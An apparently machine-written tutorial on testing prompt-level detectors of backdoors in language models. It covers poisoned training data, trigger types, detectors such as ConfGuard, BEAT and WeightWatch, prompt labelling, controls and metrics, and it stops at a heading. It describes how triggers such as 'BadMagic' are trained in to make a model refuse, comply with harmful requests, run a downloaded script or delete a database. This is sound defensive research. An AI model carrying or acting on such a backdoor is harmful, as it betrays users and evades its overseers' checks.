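# Testing Backdoor Detectors on Mixed Triggered and Benign Prompts

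## Backdoors in language models and the detectors that look for them

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker builds into a machine learning model. The model works normally until its input contains a particular feature, called the trigger, which may be a word, a sentence, a topic or a style of writing. The model then does what the attacker trained it to do, which is called the target behaviour. Much of the early research concerned image classifiers, where a backdoor can only force a wrong label. Large language models write free text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so their target behaviour can be almost anything that text can express or cause.

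*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues) describes two backdoored models. The first is a chatbot that declines to say whom a user should vote for unless the question contains both "Asian" and "#election24#", in which case it enthusiastically recommends a candidate. The second is an assistant with access to a news database. It summarises the day's news on request, but deletes the database if the request also contains "cf cf". The cases differ in who supplies the trigger, a distinction that *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) draws explicitly. Attackers who plan to type the trigger themselves choose something rare so that nobody sets it off by accident, while those who want to manipulate other people choose something those people will type, such as a politician's name.

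Attackers have an opportunity to insert backdoors because most organisations build their models from public data and from models that others have trained. It is impractical for any single organisation to vet all of this material, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors.

### How training data ties a trigger to a behaviour

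One of the simplest backdoors makes a model refuse to answer. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorLLM*, a benchmark of attacks on openly available models, include it under the name of targeted refusal. The training data consist of ordinary instructions with ordinary answers, except that in some of them the made-up word "BadMagic" appears in the instruction and a stock refusal ("I am sorry") stands where the answer should be. The researchers then fine-tuned a chat model on the mixture, which means that they trained a finished model a little further. The quantity that this training drives down has two parts:

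L = L_clean + λ · L_backdoor

L_clean measures how far the model's replies to the untouched instructions are from the ordinary answers. L_backdoor measures how far its replies to the altered instructions are from the refusal, and λ sets the weight of L_backdoor. A model that always refused would have a low L_backdoor but a high L_clean, and a model that never refused would have the reverse. Only the altered instructions contain the word "BadMagic", so the model can lower both losses by refusing when the word is present and answering when it is absent. The untouched examples help preserve ordinary behaviour because L_clean rises when the model refuses prompts without the word.

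Before the poisoning, Llama-2-7B-Chat, a chat model from Meta, gave the refusal to 0.3% of test prompts without "BadMagic" and 0.2% of those with it, so the word had essentially no effect. Afterwards, it refused 2.5% of prompts without the word and 94.5% of prompts with it. Someone who checks the poisoned model on everyday questions will notice at most a slight increase in refusals. Liu and Zou (2026) make the same point about text classifiers in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, where they write that a compromised model can appear fully functional as long as the trigger is absent from the validation data.

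The figure of 94.5% is an attack success rate. A prompt that contains the trigger is a triggered prompt, and a triggered prompt on which the model actually shows the target behaviour is an activated prompt. A benign prompt has no trigger in it. The attack success rate is then

attack success rate = activated prompts / triggered prompts

At an attack success rate of 94.5%, a test of 200 triggered prompts has 189 activated prompts and 11 that receive a normal answer despite the trigger. The difference between triggered and activated prompts hardly matters with a strong backdoor, but many backdoors are weak. When Li and colleagues used the phrase "Current year: 2024" as the trigger for the same refusal in the same model, the attack success rate was 55%. When they used that phrase to shift the sentiment of the model's answers, the rate was about 5%, so roughly 19 in 20 triggered prompts produced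 nothing unusual in the output.

Measuring an attack success rate also requires a target behaviour that can be distinguished from a correct answer. *Chain-of-Scrutiny* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2024) studies a backdoor that makes a model choose option C in multiple-choice questions, and measures it only on questions where C is wrong. Otherwise, a correct answer of C would count as a successful attack. Even without a trigger, GPT-3.5 chose C on 17% of such questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. Some papers report this share as an attack success rate "without trigger", which is a poor name for a base rate because no attack is involved.

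### Attack types

Detector studies usually group backdoors into attack types by the kind of trigger. The types' names come from the papers that introduced the attacks and can be misleading.

In text, BadNets, named after a 2017 attack on image classifiers, refers to the simplest kind of trigger, a rare or made-up word such as "BadMagic" or "cf" somewhere in the prompt. EP, one of the families that Liu and Zou test, also relies on rare tokens. AddSent inserts a whole sentence, which reads more naturally than a stray "cf" but may be unrelated to the surrounding text. SOS goes further, using contextual triggers meant to blend into the passage.

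Other triggers add no particular word, so searching the prompt for a suspicious word would not reveal them. In a sentence-structure attack (usually labelled "Syntax"), the trigger is a grammatical pattern. Wang and colleagues use sentences that open with a subordinate clause, such as "When the rain stopped, the children went out." In a writing-style attack, the trigger is the style of the whole prompt, and the same study uses the styles of the Bible, Shakespeare and poetry.

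The remaining four types appear in *BackdoorLLM*. Sleeper's trigger represents a date-like condition and follows a 2024 study by Anthropic in which a model wrote harmful code when the prompt gave a certain year. The trigger in VPI, short for virtual prompt injection, represents a topic, so the model misbehaves when the conversation turns to, say, a particular company. MTBA gives the model several triggers, any one of which can activate the backdoor, and CTBA spreads several triggers across the same prompt.

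The benchmark's attacks are less varied than their names suggest, however. Its Sleeper trigger is always the phrase "Current year: 2024" and its VPI trigger is always the phrase "Discussing OpenAI", both at the start of the instruction. MTBA and CTBA reuse those two phrases together with "BadMagic". All five of the benchmark's data-poisoning attacks therefore use only three fixed strings, and a detector that flags its VPI prompts has detected a phrase, which is easier than detecting a topic.

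The attack type also does not determine the target behaviour. Li, Huang and colleagues pair each of their five triggers with four targets: a wrong sentiment label, a slanted opinion, a refusal, and compliance with harmful requests that the model would normally refuse. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) call the last of these backdoor unalignment in *Probe before You Talk*. Wang and colleagues mostly train their models to output one fixed shell command that downloads and runs a script. For a detector that examines the model's output, the target can matter more than the trigger, because a fixed command is the same string every time, while compliance with harmful requests produces a different text for each request and leaves no single output to recognise.

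### Verdicts on prompts and verdicts on models

A prompt-level detector runs while the model is in use and decides whether each incoming prompt is triggered. The operator can block a flagged prompt or send it to a human reviewer. A model-level detector examines a whole model, normally before deployment, and decides whether it contains a backdoor. The programme that Reese and colleagues describe concentrated on inspecting finished models, because an organisation that downloads or buys a model often cannot see its training data.

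BAIT, a model-level detector by Shen and colleagues, tries to reconstruct the target behaviour without first finding the trigger. The defender takes a small set of harmless prompts, 20 by default, and forces the model to begin its reply to each with a given token. If the token is "Click", a clean model continues with something related to the prompt, such as national parks if the prompt was about parks. A model with a backdoor whose target is "Click [some address] for more information" tends to complete that sentence whatever the prompt was, because training has made each word of the target a strong predictor of the next. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as a starting point, follows the most likely continuations, and reports a backdoor if one sequence keeps a high average probability across all the prompts. It needs the model's next-token probabilities but not its weights, and it is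 designed mainly for backdoors that produce the same target text every time.

Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models, with each model counting as one case. A prompt-level test may use a single model and have thousands of cases, since each prompt counts as one. Both kinds of study report false positive rates, but the rate is the share of clean models flagged in the first kind and the share of benign prompts flagged in the second.

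The same false positive rate produces far more false alarms in a prompt-level detector than in a model-level one. At a rate of 1%, a company that vets ten clean models a year with a model-level detector can expect about one false alarm a decade. If one of those models then receives 100,000 benign prompts a day, a prompt-level detector raises about 1,000 false alarms a day. A miss also has wider effects at the model level, because it lets through every triggered prompt sent to the backdoored model rather than a single prompt.

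There is also no way to convert one rate into the other. Researchers generally test prompt-level detectors on models they know are backdoored, so the data contain no clean models on which a model-level false alarm could occur. Liu and Zou describe the two kinds of detector as complementary, which seems right, since an operator who learns that a model has a backdoor still doesn't know which incoming prompts trigger it.

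### What each prompt-level detector scores

Most prompt-level detectors give each prompt a suspicion score and flag it if the score passes a threshold that someone has to choose. Detectors differ in what they measure, and each can react only to the trace it measures, so a detector's design gives some idea of which attacks it will miss.

Detectors also differ in the access they need. Yi and colleagues distinguish white-box detectors, which read the model's parameters, from grey-box detectors, which read its output probabilities, and black-box detectors, which use only the output text or label. Papers use these terms differently. Wang and colleagues call their detector black-box, but it reads a probability for every token, which makes it grey-box under Yi and colleagues' definitions.

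**Perplexity and ONION.** Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. It is the geometric mean of the inverse probabilities the model gives the tokens, so a text whose tokens each get a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20. As a baseline, Wang and colleagues compute each prompt's perplexity with GPT-2, a small older model, and flag the prompt if the result is more than three standard deviations above the average of a clean data set. ONION deletes each word in turn and measures how much the perplexity falls. If it falls a lot, ONION treats the word as a possible trigger and removes it.

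Both methods work on the prompt's text and need no access to the suspect model's internals. ONION was designed as a filter, so using it as a detector requires a rule for what counts as a detection. Wang and colleagues run the cleaned prompt through the model and count a detection if the output changes from malicious to benign. This works in a laboratory, where the tester can recognise the target behaviour. A defender who does not know the target behaviour would have to use the drop in perplexity as the score.

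**CleanGen.** The algorithm in *CleanGen* (2024) compares the suspect model with a second, reference model that presumably does not share the backdoor. For each token that the suspect model writes, the suspicion score is

s = P(token | text so far) / P_ref(token | text so far)

where P is the suspect model's probability and P_ref the reference model's. If the suspect model gives a token a probability of 0.98 and the reference model gives it 0.01, the score is 98. In *BackdoorLLM*, any token with a score of 20 or more counts as suspicious. CleanGen discards such a token and lets the reference model supply another, so the user gets a repaired answer and no verdict on the prompt. For a verdict, Wang and colleagues compare the original answer with the repaired one and flag the prompt if the two differ too much in meaning. The method needs token probabilities and a clean reference model with the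 same token vocabulary, which may be hard to come by.

**ConfGuard**, Wang and colleagues' own detector, needs no second model. It tracks the probability of each token the suspect model generates and flags the output when more than ten in a row exceed 0.99. The method relies on the target text being repeated in training. If an attacker poisons 10% of 10,000 examples and training passes over the data three times, the target text appears 3,000 times and each ordinary answer three times. The model nearly memorizes the target and generates it with very high confidence, whereas a normal answer contains points where several continuations are plausible. ConfGuard needs only the probability of the most likely token, which many commercial services provide, but it can't detect a backdoor until the model starts producing the target text.

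**Chain-of-Scrutiny** relies on the idea that a backdoor is a shortcut from trigger to answer that skips reasoning. The defender shows the model a worked example of careful step-by-step reasoning, asks it to reason through the user's question in the same way, and compares the result with the model's original answer. The method raises an alarm if the new answer differs from the original, if the reasoning contradicts the original answer, or if the reasoning mentions a trigger or a special rule. In the experiments, GPT-4 made this comparison. The method needs only ordinary text access, and its output is yes or no, with no score to adjust. Li, Mao and colleagues wrote the attack into the prompt, as instructions with examples, instead of training it into the models. A model following a written rule may reveal it in its reasoning more readily than one that learned the behavior in training.

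**Groundedness Drift.** Liu and Zou also work with explanations, but they check them against the prompt instead of the answer. Their detector is for models that sort texts into categories, such as toxic and harmless. It asks for a label and a short explanation, then computes

drift = 1 − max(word overlap, clause similarity)

Word overlap is the share of the explanation's content words that also occur in the prompt. Clause similarity compares the explanation with each clause of the prompt and keeps the best match, giving more weight to distinctive words. If four of an explanation's five content words come from the prompt, the overlap is 0.8 and the drift is at most 0.2. High drift suggests that something other than the visible content decided the label. The defender needs only one query per prompt and the model's text output, plus a set of clean examples to set the threshold. An attacker can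 also train the model to give convincing explanations, so the study adds a second procedure, Unsupported Groundedness. It has the model quote its evidence, then checks whether the model still picks the same label when it sees only the quotation.

*BBCaL* (Hu, Guan and colleagues, 2024) looks for triggered inputs by checking how the model's label changes when the input is disturbed. The method was designed for images, to which it adds random noise at several strengths. A benign image typically keeps its label under slight noise and loses it under moderate noise, because the label depends on the picture's content. A triggered image's label depends mainly on the trigger, so it responds differently as the noise grows. The score measures how consistent the labels stay, and the defender needs only the inputs and the labels the model returns. Text has no obvious equivalent of adding a little noise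 to every pixel, so Liu and Zou edited the wording instead when they adapted BBCaL for comparison, and their version tests the idea more than the original method.

BEAT, a detector by Yi and colleagues, covers only backdoors that switch off a model's refusals. Its probe is a harmful request that the model almost always refuses. BEAT attaches each user prompt to the probe and checks whether the model still refuses. Benign prompts and harmful prompts without the trigger change little, but a triggered prompt switches off the refusals, so the model begins to comply with the probe as well. Checking for refusals avoids the problem that compliance looks different for every request, since refusals look much the same.

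BEAT measures the change by sampling several replies to the probe alone and several to the probe with the prompt attached. It keeps only the first few words of each reply (ten, for example) and turns them into vectors that represent their meaning. The score is the earth mover's distance between the two sets of vectors, which is the smallest total distance needed to match one set to the other. A probe that the model already answers sometimes would be a poor choice, because its refusal rate has less room to fall. BEAT needs access only to the model's text output, but it requires several extra replies for every prompt.

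**WeightWatch.** Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, need far more access than anyone else on this list: the full weights of the suspect model and of the base model from which someone fine-tuned it. Subtracting one set from the other leaves the changes that fine-tuning made,

ΔW = W_fine-tuned − W_base

Singular value decomposition, a standard technique from linear algebra, then finds the directions in which those changes alter a layer's output most. WeightWatch keeps the top 20 directions for each of two weight matrices in every layer, or 40 per layer. The working assumption is that if fine-tuning put in a backdoor, some of these directions correspond to it.

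As the model processes a prompt, WeightWatch computes the cosine similarity between the internal activity at each token and each direction. It records the lowest and highest values seen so far for each direction on normal traffic, and flags a prompt if any token falls outside the range for any direction. The range then widens to include the new value, so an identical prompt would not be flagged again. The defender does not need the trigger or any of the fine-tuning data, but does need a base model to subtract, which rules out most models that are available only through a paid interface.

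## Choosing and labelling the triggered and benign prompts

To score a prompt-level detector, the tester needs prompts whose correct labels are known. Testers know which prompts contain the trigger because they inserted it, but a prompt can contain the trigger without activating the backdoor. If a tester adds "BadMagic" to 100 questions and the model refuses 80 of them, they have to decide whether the detector should flag all 100 or only those 80.

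### Trigger present or backdoor activated

The choice can reverse a comparison between detectors. Suppose two detectors are tested on these 100 triggered prompts and 100 benign ones. The first examines the model's output, as ConfGuard does. It flags 78 of the 80 activated prompts but only 2 of the other 20, because the model answered those normally. The second examines the wording of the prompt and flags 76 of the 80 and 19 of the 20. Each wrongly flags 3 benign prompts. Recall is the share of positive cases (those the detector should flag) that it does flag, so it depends on which prompts count as positive.

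| What counts as positive | Output-based detector | Prompt-based detector |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 triggered prompts | recall 80%, false positive rate 3% | recall 95%, false positive rate 3% |
| The 80 activated prompts; the tester drops the other 20 | recall 97.5%, false positive rate 3% | recall 95%, false positive rate 3% |
| The 80 activated prompts; the tester counts the other 20 as benign | recall 97.5%, false positive rate 4.2% | recall 95%, false positive rate 18.3% |

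The prompt-based detector does much better when every triggered prompt counts as a positive, but the output-based detector has slightly higher recall when only activated prompts count. In the bottom row, 19 of the prompt-based detector's 22 false alarms are prompts in which it correctly found the trigger, so that row makes it look worse at finding triggers than it is.

In the ConfGuard study, Wang and colleagues count a sample as positive only if the model's output contains the complete target text. This suits their detector because there is nothing for it to detect when the model answers normally. Each test set has equal numbers of prompts with and without the trigger. The prompts come from two sets of multiple-choice questions, CommonsenseQA (1,221 test questions) and SIQA (1,950), and from UltraChat, a collection of chat conversations (500 prompts). The rule does not specify how to handle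 triggered prompts that fail to activate the backdoor, but this can be worked out from the published rates.

With 500 triggered and 500 benign UltraChat prompts, every rate should be a multiple of 0.2%, because one prompt is 0.2% of 500. For the trigger in the style of the Bible, Wang and colleagues report recalls of 99.65% for ConfGuard, 48.25% for CleanGen and 7.69% for ONION, with false positive rates of 4.90%, 2.38% and 2.24%. None of these is a multiple of 0.2%. All six fit a test with 286 positive and 714 negative cases: 285, 138 and 22 out of 286, and 35, 17 and 16 out of 714. The two groups add up to 1,000, so no prompt dropped out. The likeliest explanation is that at least 214 triggered prompts failed to produce the full target and moved to the benign side, where they made up about 30% of the cases. (The perplexity baseline's rates do not fit this split, so its test may have differed.)

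On CommonsenseQA, prompts seem to have moved the other way, from benign to positive. For the rare-word trigger, the rates of the same three detectors fit 2,413 positive cases and 29 negative ones, if the researchers truncated decimals instead of rounding them. Only 1,221 of the prompts contained the trigger, so at least 1,192 of the positive cases would be benign prompts on which the model produced the malicious command anyway. If this reconstruction is right, the backdoor fired on nearly every prompt, and ConfGuard's reported false positive rate of 13.79% for this attack means 4 prompts out of 29.

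A prompt should therefore be labelled as activated only if it contains the trigger and the model's output shows the target behaviour. Checking for the trigger matters most when models occasionally show that behaviour without the trigger. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied language models that fill in the words of an answer in parallel instead of writing from left to right. One of their backdoors made a model comply with harmful requests. The model complied with 89% of the requests that contained the trigger and 18% of the same requests without it. The researchers attributed the 18% to the model's own tendency to comply.

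Studies also differ in how much of the target must appear for an attack to count as successful. ConfGuard does not count an output that breaks off halfway through the malicious command. Wang, Lin and colleagues had another language model judge each answer and told it to accept partial or paraphrased versions of the target. The same answer could therefore count as a failed attack in one study and a successful one in the other, so a study that labels by activation should state its criterion along with its results.

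I think the better main label for most testers is whether a prompt contains the trigger, because they know this before running any model and it stays the same for every detector.

A label based on the trigger's presence also stays fixed when random sampling makes the same prompt activate the backdoor on one run and not on the next. Activation is a better indicator of harm. Liu and Zou report a figure for each kind of label. Their AUROC, the chance that a random triggered prompt gets a higher suspicion score than a random benign one, uses all triggered prompts. Their residual attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts that both activate the backdoor and get past the detector. In the invented example, this rate is 2% for the output-based detector and 4% for the prompt-based one, down from 80% with no detector.

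### Controls for everything except the trigger

If the triggered prompts differ from the benign ones in topic, length or tone, a detector can score well by using those differences to tell them apart, without detecting any backdoor.

Wang, Lin and colleagues built each test from 100 prompts, using every prompt once with the trigger and once without. Both groups then have the same topics and phrasing, so a detector cannot separate them by subject matter. This works well when the trigger is a rare word, which the tester can delete, but a writing style or sentence structure has no part to delete. For the sentence-structure attack on ConfGuard, Wang and colleagues used a program that rephrases each input to fit a grammatical template. If the benign version is the original prompt, a detector could score well by recognising machine paraphrase. Running the benign prompts through the same program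 with a different template would reduce this difference between the groups.

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) gave the same triggered prompts to a backdoored model and to the clean model it came from, so they could attribute differences in internal activity to the changed weights. They used the comparison to find internal features linked to backdoors, but it also works as a control in a detector test. If a detector flags the triggered prompts just as often on the clean model, it is reacting to odd wording. A perplexity filter will always flag them equally often, because it doesn't use the suspect model. In the tests by Wang, Lin and colleagues, its AUROC on coding prompts was 0.608 for both of the backdoored models they tried. Such a filter may still be useful, but its score can't show whether the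 model has a backdoor.

Testers should run benign prompts on the clean model too. Wang, Lin and colleagues found that their detector, UNMASK, flagged 5.2% to 7.6% of them there, close to the 5% they had set the threshold for. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) includes the same control for two ways of searching a model for triggers. Feeding a model's output back to it as the next input produced 2 false alarms in 1,185 rounds on clean models, apparently because ordinary conversation had become strange. Repeating the same prompt produced none in 1,200.

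**Harmful prompts without the trigger.** Many backdoors make a model comply with harmful requests, so the triggered prompts used to test for them are also harmful. If the benign prompts are all ordinary chat, a filter that flags every harmful request gets 100% recall with no false positives, even though it has no information about triggers. If half of the benign prompts are replaced with harmful requests that lack the trigger, the filter's false positive rate rises to 50%.

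In a case study, Zhong and Raghunathan examined one poisoned model, which refused harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. They took the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, a public test set, and had GPT-4.1 write a benign prompt with similar syntax for each. They then recorded the poisoned model's internal activity just before it answered the benign prompts, the harmful requests with the trigger, and the same requests without it.

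One of their methods was a probe, a direction in the model's internal activity that should correspond to some concept. They obtained it by subtracting the activity for one sentence from the activity for a contrasting one, such as an instruction to say cheerful words and an instruction to curse. The probes separated harmful from benign prompts, but did not cleanly separate prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. A direction taken from the weight changes, the basis of WeightWatch, did separate them, whether or not the prompts were harmful. The comparison is qualitative and covers one selected direction in one model. It still illustrates well why the test has to include harmful prompts without the trigger, because the probes for harm would otherwise have looked like backdoor detectors.

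A tester can also add the trigger to benign prompts. Zhong and Raghunathan did this when they trained their own backdoored models, using 313 harmful and 313 benign prompts, each with and without the trigger, for a total of 1,252 examples. Testing a detector on the same four groups would show separately how it responds to harm and to the trigger.

**Near-triggers** are prompts that contain part of the trigger or something close to it. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) has a systematic set of them for an image generator whose trigger is a whole scene, a cat chasing a butterfly in a yard. The prompts leave out the cat, the chase, the butterfly or the yard, or two of these at once. For a language model whose backdoor requires two words together, the obvious near-triggers are prompts with only one of the words.

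The label of a near-trigger needs checking against the model's behaviour. Zhong and Raghunathan found that "2024" alone reliably set off a Sleeper-type backdoor they tried to train, and they left that type out of the set they trained themselves. For their two-word backdoors, they added one of the words to about half of the training prompts that lacked the full trigger, so that the model would learn to ignore a single word. If a near-trigger activates a backdoor, the real trigger is broader than the attacker intended, and a detector that flags the prompt is correct.

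### Where the benign prompts come from

Benign prompts should not contain the trigger, but some may if the trigger is a common word. In one backdoored model that Zhong and Raghunathan tested, any of "2024", "BadMagic" and "OpenAI" activated the backdoor. WeightWatch flagged only 27% of triggered prompts before the model began its answer, and 67% by the end of the answer. Zhong and Raghunathan attributed the misses to "2024" and "OpenAI" appearing in the ordinary conversations used to set WeightWatch's normal ranges. With three made-up words as triggers, the figures rose to 53% and 70%. This contamination therefore seems to explain many of the misses before the answer began, but few of those that remained by its end.

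Benign prompts can also vary greatly in how hard they are to classify. Yi and colleagues originally measured BEAT's false positive rate on 100 short prompts from UltraChat. Zhong and Raghunathan measured it on a mixture of UltraChat and WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT that includes jailbreak attempts and long instructions. At a false positive rate of 2% on this mixture, BEAT caught between 0.3% and 32% of triggered prompts, depending on which of five poisoned models it protected.

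One cause was harmless text such as a request to summarise "the passage above". When this request was attached to BEAT's harmful probe, the model summarised the probe instead of refusing, which BEAT treats as a sign of a trigger. A hundred short chat prompts may contain no such case. Some testers go further and choose benign prompts that resemble the target behaviour, such as requests that a normal model would refuse.

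A detector's false positive rate can vary between sources of prompts, even when it is low. For one poisoned model, WeightWatch flagged 0.39% of multiple-choice questions from MMLU, 0.78% of held-out prompts from the UltraChat and WildChat mixture, and 1.30% of 1,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of conversations. A single pooled rate would depend on how many prompts the tester took from each source.

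### Equal numbers on both sides

ConfGuard, UNMASK and the classifier of Mahmoud and colleagues were all tested on equal numbers of triggered and benign prompts. An even split is useful when the number of prompts is limited, because a set of 200 then has 100 for measuring misses and 100 for measuring false alarms. With 10 triggered prompts and 190 benign ones, each miss would lower recall by ten percentage points.

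A balanced set also prevents a detector from scoring well by always answering "benign". That answer is right 95% of the time on a set with 5% triggered prompts, but only half the time on a balanced one. Wang, Lin and colleagues compared UNMASK with STRIP, an older detector that they adapted to their models. STRIP flagged only about 5% of the triggered prompts and about 5% of the benign ones, so its accuracy on balanced sets was between 47% and 51%. With the same error rates, its accuracy would have been about 90% on a set with 5% triggered prompts.

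The main drawback of an even split is that triggered prompts will rarely be half of real traffic, and precision (the share of flagged prompts that are triggered) depends on that proportion. Mahmoud and colleagues also note that their detection tests are controlled comparisons of clean and triggered prompts, whereas real use may involve ambiguous inputs and multi-turn conversations.

For some detectors, the proportion of triggered prompts changes which prompts they flag as well as the scores. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a batch of data varies most. One of the main directions separated the triggered prompts from the rest when the batch contained 313 of them, but none did when it contained 10, because so few prompts contributed little to the overall variation. A balanced set would therefore overstate the performance of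 any detector that looks for clusters in the test batch.

WeightWatch widens its normal range after every alarm, so an alarm on one prompt can make it less likely to flag later prompts with the same trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan report how often it catches a trigger "on first sight". Sending it 100 prompts with the same trigger in a row, without resetting the range, would not measure that rate.

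### How many prompts each rate needs

A measured rate is an estimate, and its uncertainty depends on the number of prompts behind it. If a detector flags a share p of n independent prompts, a common 95% interval for the true rate is the Wilson interval:

[ p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 95 detected prompts out of 100, this gives 0.933 ± 0.045, or about 89% to 98%. For 90 out of 100, the interval is about 83% to 94%, so separate samples of this size give only weak evidence that the detector with 95 is better. Detecting 285 out of 300 is also 95% recall, but the larger sample narrows the interval to about 92% to 97%. For ConfGuard's 4 false alarms on what appear to be 29 negative cases, the interval for the false alarm rate is about 5% to 31%.

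False positive rates are harder to measure because the rates that matter are so small. If a detector's actual false positive rate is f, the chance that it raises no false alarms on n benign prompts is (1 − f)ⁿ. When a test produces no false alarms, setting this chance to 5% and solving for f gives an upper bound of roughly 3/n, known as the rule of three. The last column below applies the bound to a service that receives 100,000 benign prompts a day.

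| Benign prompts tested, with no false alarm | 95% upper bound on the false positive rate | False alarms a day still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |

A detector that raises no false alarms on 100 benign prompts could still raise too many to be usable on a busy service. To show that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 benign prompts with no false alarms, or about 4,700 with one.

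The same arithmetic applies to the two search methods in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*. Repeating the prompt produced no false alarms in 1,200 rounds, so its false-alarm rate is probably below about 0.25%. The other method produced 2 in 1,185, which gives an interval of about 0.05% to 0.6%. These ranges overlap, so the counts do not establish that repeating the prompt has the lower false-alarm rate.

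The benign set often needs to be much larger than the triggered set. An error of a few percentage points in recall seldom changes a decision, but the same error in the false positive rate can mean thousands of extra alarms. Zhong and Raghunathan used about 5,000 held-out benign conversations and, for some of their models, 313 triggered prompts. With 5,000 benign prompts, a false positive rate of 0.84% has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6% to 1.1%.

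Reusing prompts does not help much. Wang, Lin and colleagues averaged UNMASK's accuracy over 30 random splits of the same 100 benign prompts, each with 50 to set the threshold and 50 to test. Averaging makes the result depend less on any one split, but it still rests on 100 prompts.

*Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (2026) attaches 95% bootstrap intervals to its detection rates. A bootstrap draws many new samples from the test items, with replacement, and measures how much the rate varies among them. This is convenient for AUROC, which has no simple formula like the one above. The bootstrap fails when there are no false alarms, because every new sample also has none and the interval shrinks to zero.

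All these calculations assume independent prompts. Suppose that 3,000 benign prompts consist of 300 questions with ten rewordings each. A standard correction from survey statistics divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ measures how similar the detector's results are within a group. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the 3,000 prompts provide about as much information as 545 independent ones, and the upper bound on the false-alarm rate when no false alarms occur rises from 0.1% to about 0.55%.

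### A protocol for building the test

1. Write down the trigger, the target behaviour and the criterion for activation before running the detector. If a language model judges the outputs, fix its instructions now.

2. Collect ordinary prompts from several sources that resemble the expected traffic. Include long instructions and pasted documents as well as short questions.

3. Remove exact duplicates, then near-duplicates such as rewordings and prompts from the same template. Zhong and Raghunathan noticed repetition in WildChat and kept a random third of it, but random selection only thins out duplicates.

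4. Search the benign prompts for the trigger and its parts. Remove prompts that contain the full trigger, and move those that contain a part of it to the near-trigger group.

5. Split the prompts into a calibration set, used only to set the detector's threshold, and a test set. Keep all prompts from one conversation, user or template on the same side, and reserve at least one whole source for the test. If the prompts have dates, put the later ones in the test, as Zhong and Raghunathan did with their last tenth.

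6. Make a triggered and an untriggered version of each prompt in a subset of the test. If the target is harmful compliance, cross harmful and harmless prompts with the presence and absence of the trigger. Add the near-triggers, and then enough further benign prompts to reach the required bound on the false positive rate.

7. Run the backdoored model on everything without the detector. Record for each prompt whether it contains the trigger and whether the output shows the target behaviour. Report the attack success rate, and also how often the target appears without the trigger. If that happens often, the backdoor is not working as intended and the test needs a different model.

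8. Run the detector with its threshold fixed, resetting any memory it keeps between prompts. Repeat the run on a clean version of the model.

9. Report the number of prompts and the number flagged for every group and source, with an interval for each rate. Give recall for all triggered prompts and for activated prompts separately, and keep unactivated prompts out of the benign count.

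## Precision, recall, F1 and false positive rate on balanced and unbalanced sets

Each prompt in a labelled test set is either triggered or benign, and the detector either flags it or doesn't, so every prompt falls into one of four groups. The prompt-based detector in the invented example above flagged 95 of 100 triggered prompts and 3 of 100 benign ones, which gives the counts in the following table.

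| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered | 95 true positives (TP) | 5 false negatives (FN) | 100 |
| Benign | 3 false positives (FP) | 97 true negatives (TN) | 100 |

Four scores follow from these counts:

recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 95/100 = 95%

false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN) = 3/100 = 3%

precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 95/98 = 97%

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 190/198 = 0.96

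Recall and the false positive rate each come from a single row of the table, so neither depends on how many prompts of the other kind are in the test. Precision comes from a column, which contains both kinds. If the tester adds 900 benign prompts and the detector flags 27 of them, recall stays at 95% and the false positive rate at 3%, but precision falls to 76% and F1 to 0.84, because there are now 30 false alarms alongside the same 95 correct detections.

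F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. A detector with a precision of 100% and a recall of 1% has an F1 of 0.02, whereas the ordinary average would be about 50%. The second form of the formula shows that a miss and a false alarm lower F1 by similar amounts, even if one does more harm in practice, and that true negatives do not affect it. If the 900 extra benign prompts were easy and the detector flagged none of them, F1 would stay at 0.96 while the false positive rate fell from 3% to 0.3%. A low false positive rate can therefore result from easy benign prompts.

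### The score for flagging everything

A program that flags every prompt has a recall and a false positive rate of 100%. Its precision equals the fraction of prompts that are triggered. On a balanced set that fraction is 50%, so the program's F1 is 2 · 0.5 · 1 / 1.5, or 0.67. Flagging each prompt by coin toss gives an F1 of only 0.50 on the same set.

On a balanced set, a program that flags every prompt has an F1 of 0.67, even though it is useless. A detector that catches half of the triggered prompts and never raises a false alarm has the same F1, so F1 alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

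In Wang and colleagues' comparison of detectors, the perplexity baseline flags almost everything when tested on the SIQA questions with the rare-word trigger (BadNets). Its recall is 99.16% and its false positive rate is 97.49%. On a balanced set, its precision would be 50.4% and its F1 0.669, against 0.667 for flagging everything. CleanGen has a lower recall on the same backdoor, 94.51%, but its false positive rate is 1.25%, which gives an F1 of 0.97. Ranking by recall alone would put the perplexity baseline first, but Wang and colleagues also report the false positive rate, so readers can see the problem.

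A detector that flags every prompt has an F1 of 2π / (1 + π), where π is the share of prompts that are triggered. This is 0.89 when 80% of the prompts are triggered, 0.18 when 10% are, and 0.02 when 1% are. An F1 of 0.70 is very good on a set with 1% triggered prompts and mediocre on a balanced set, but on a set with 80% triggered prompts it is lower than the score from flagging everything.

### Precision at other trigger shares

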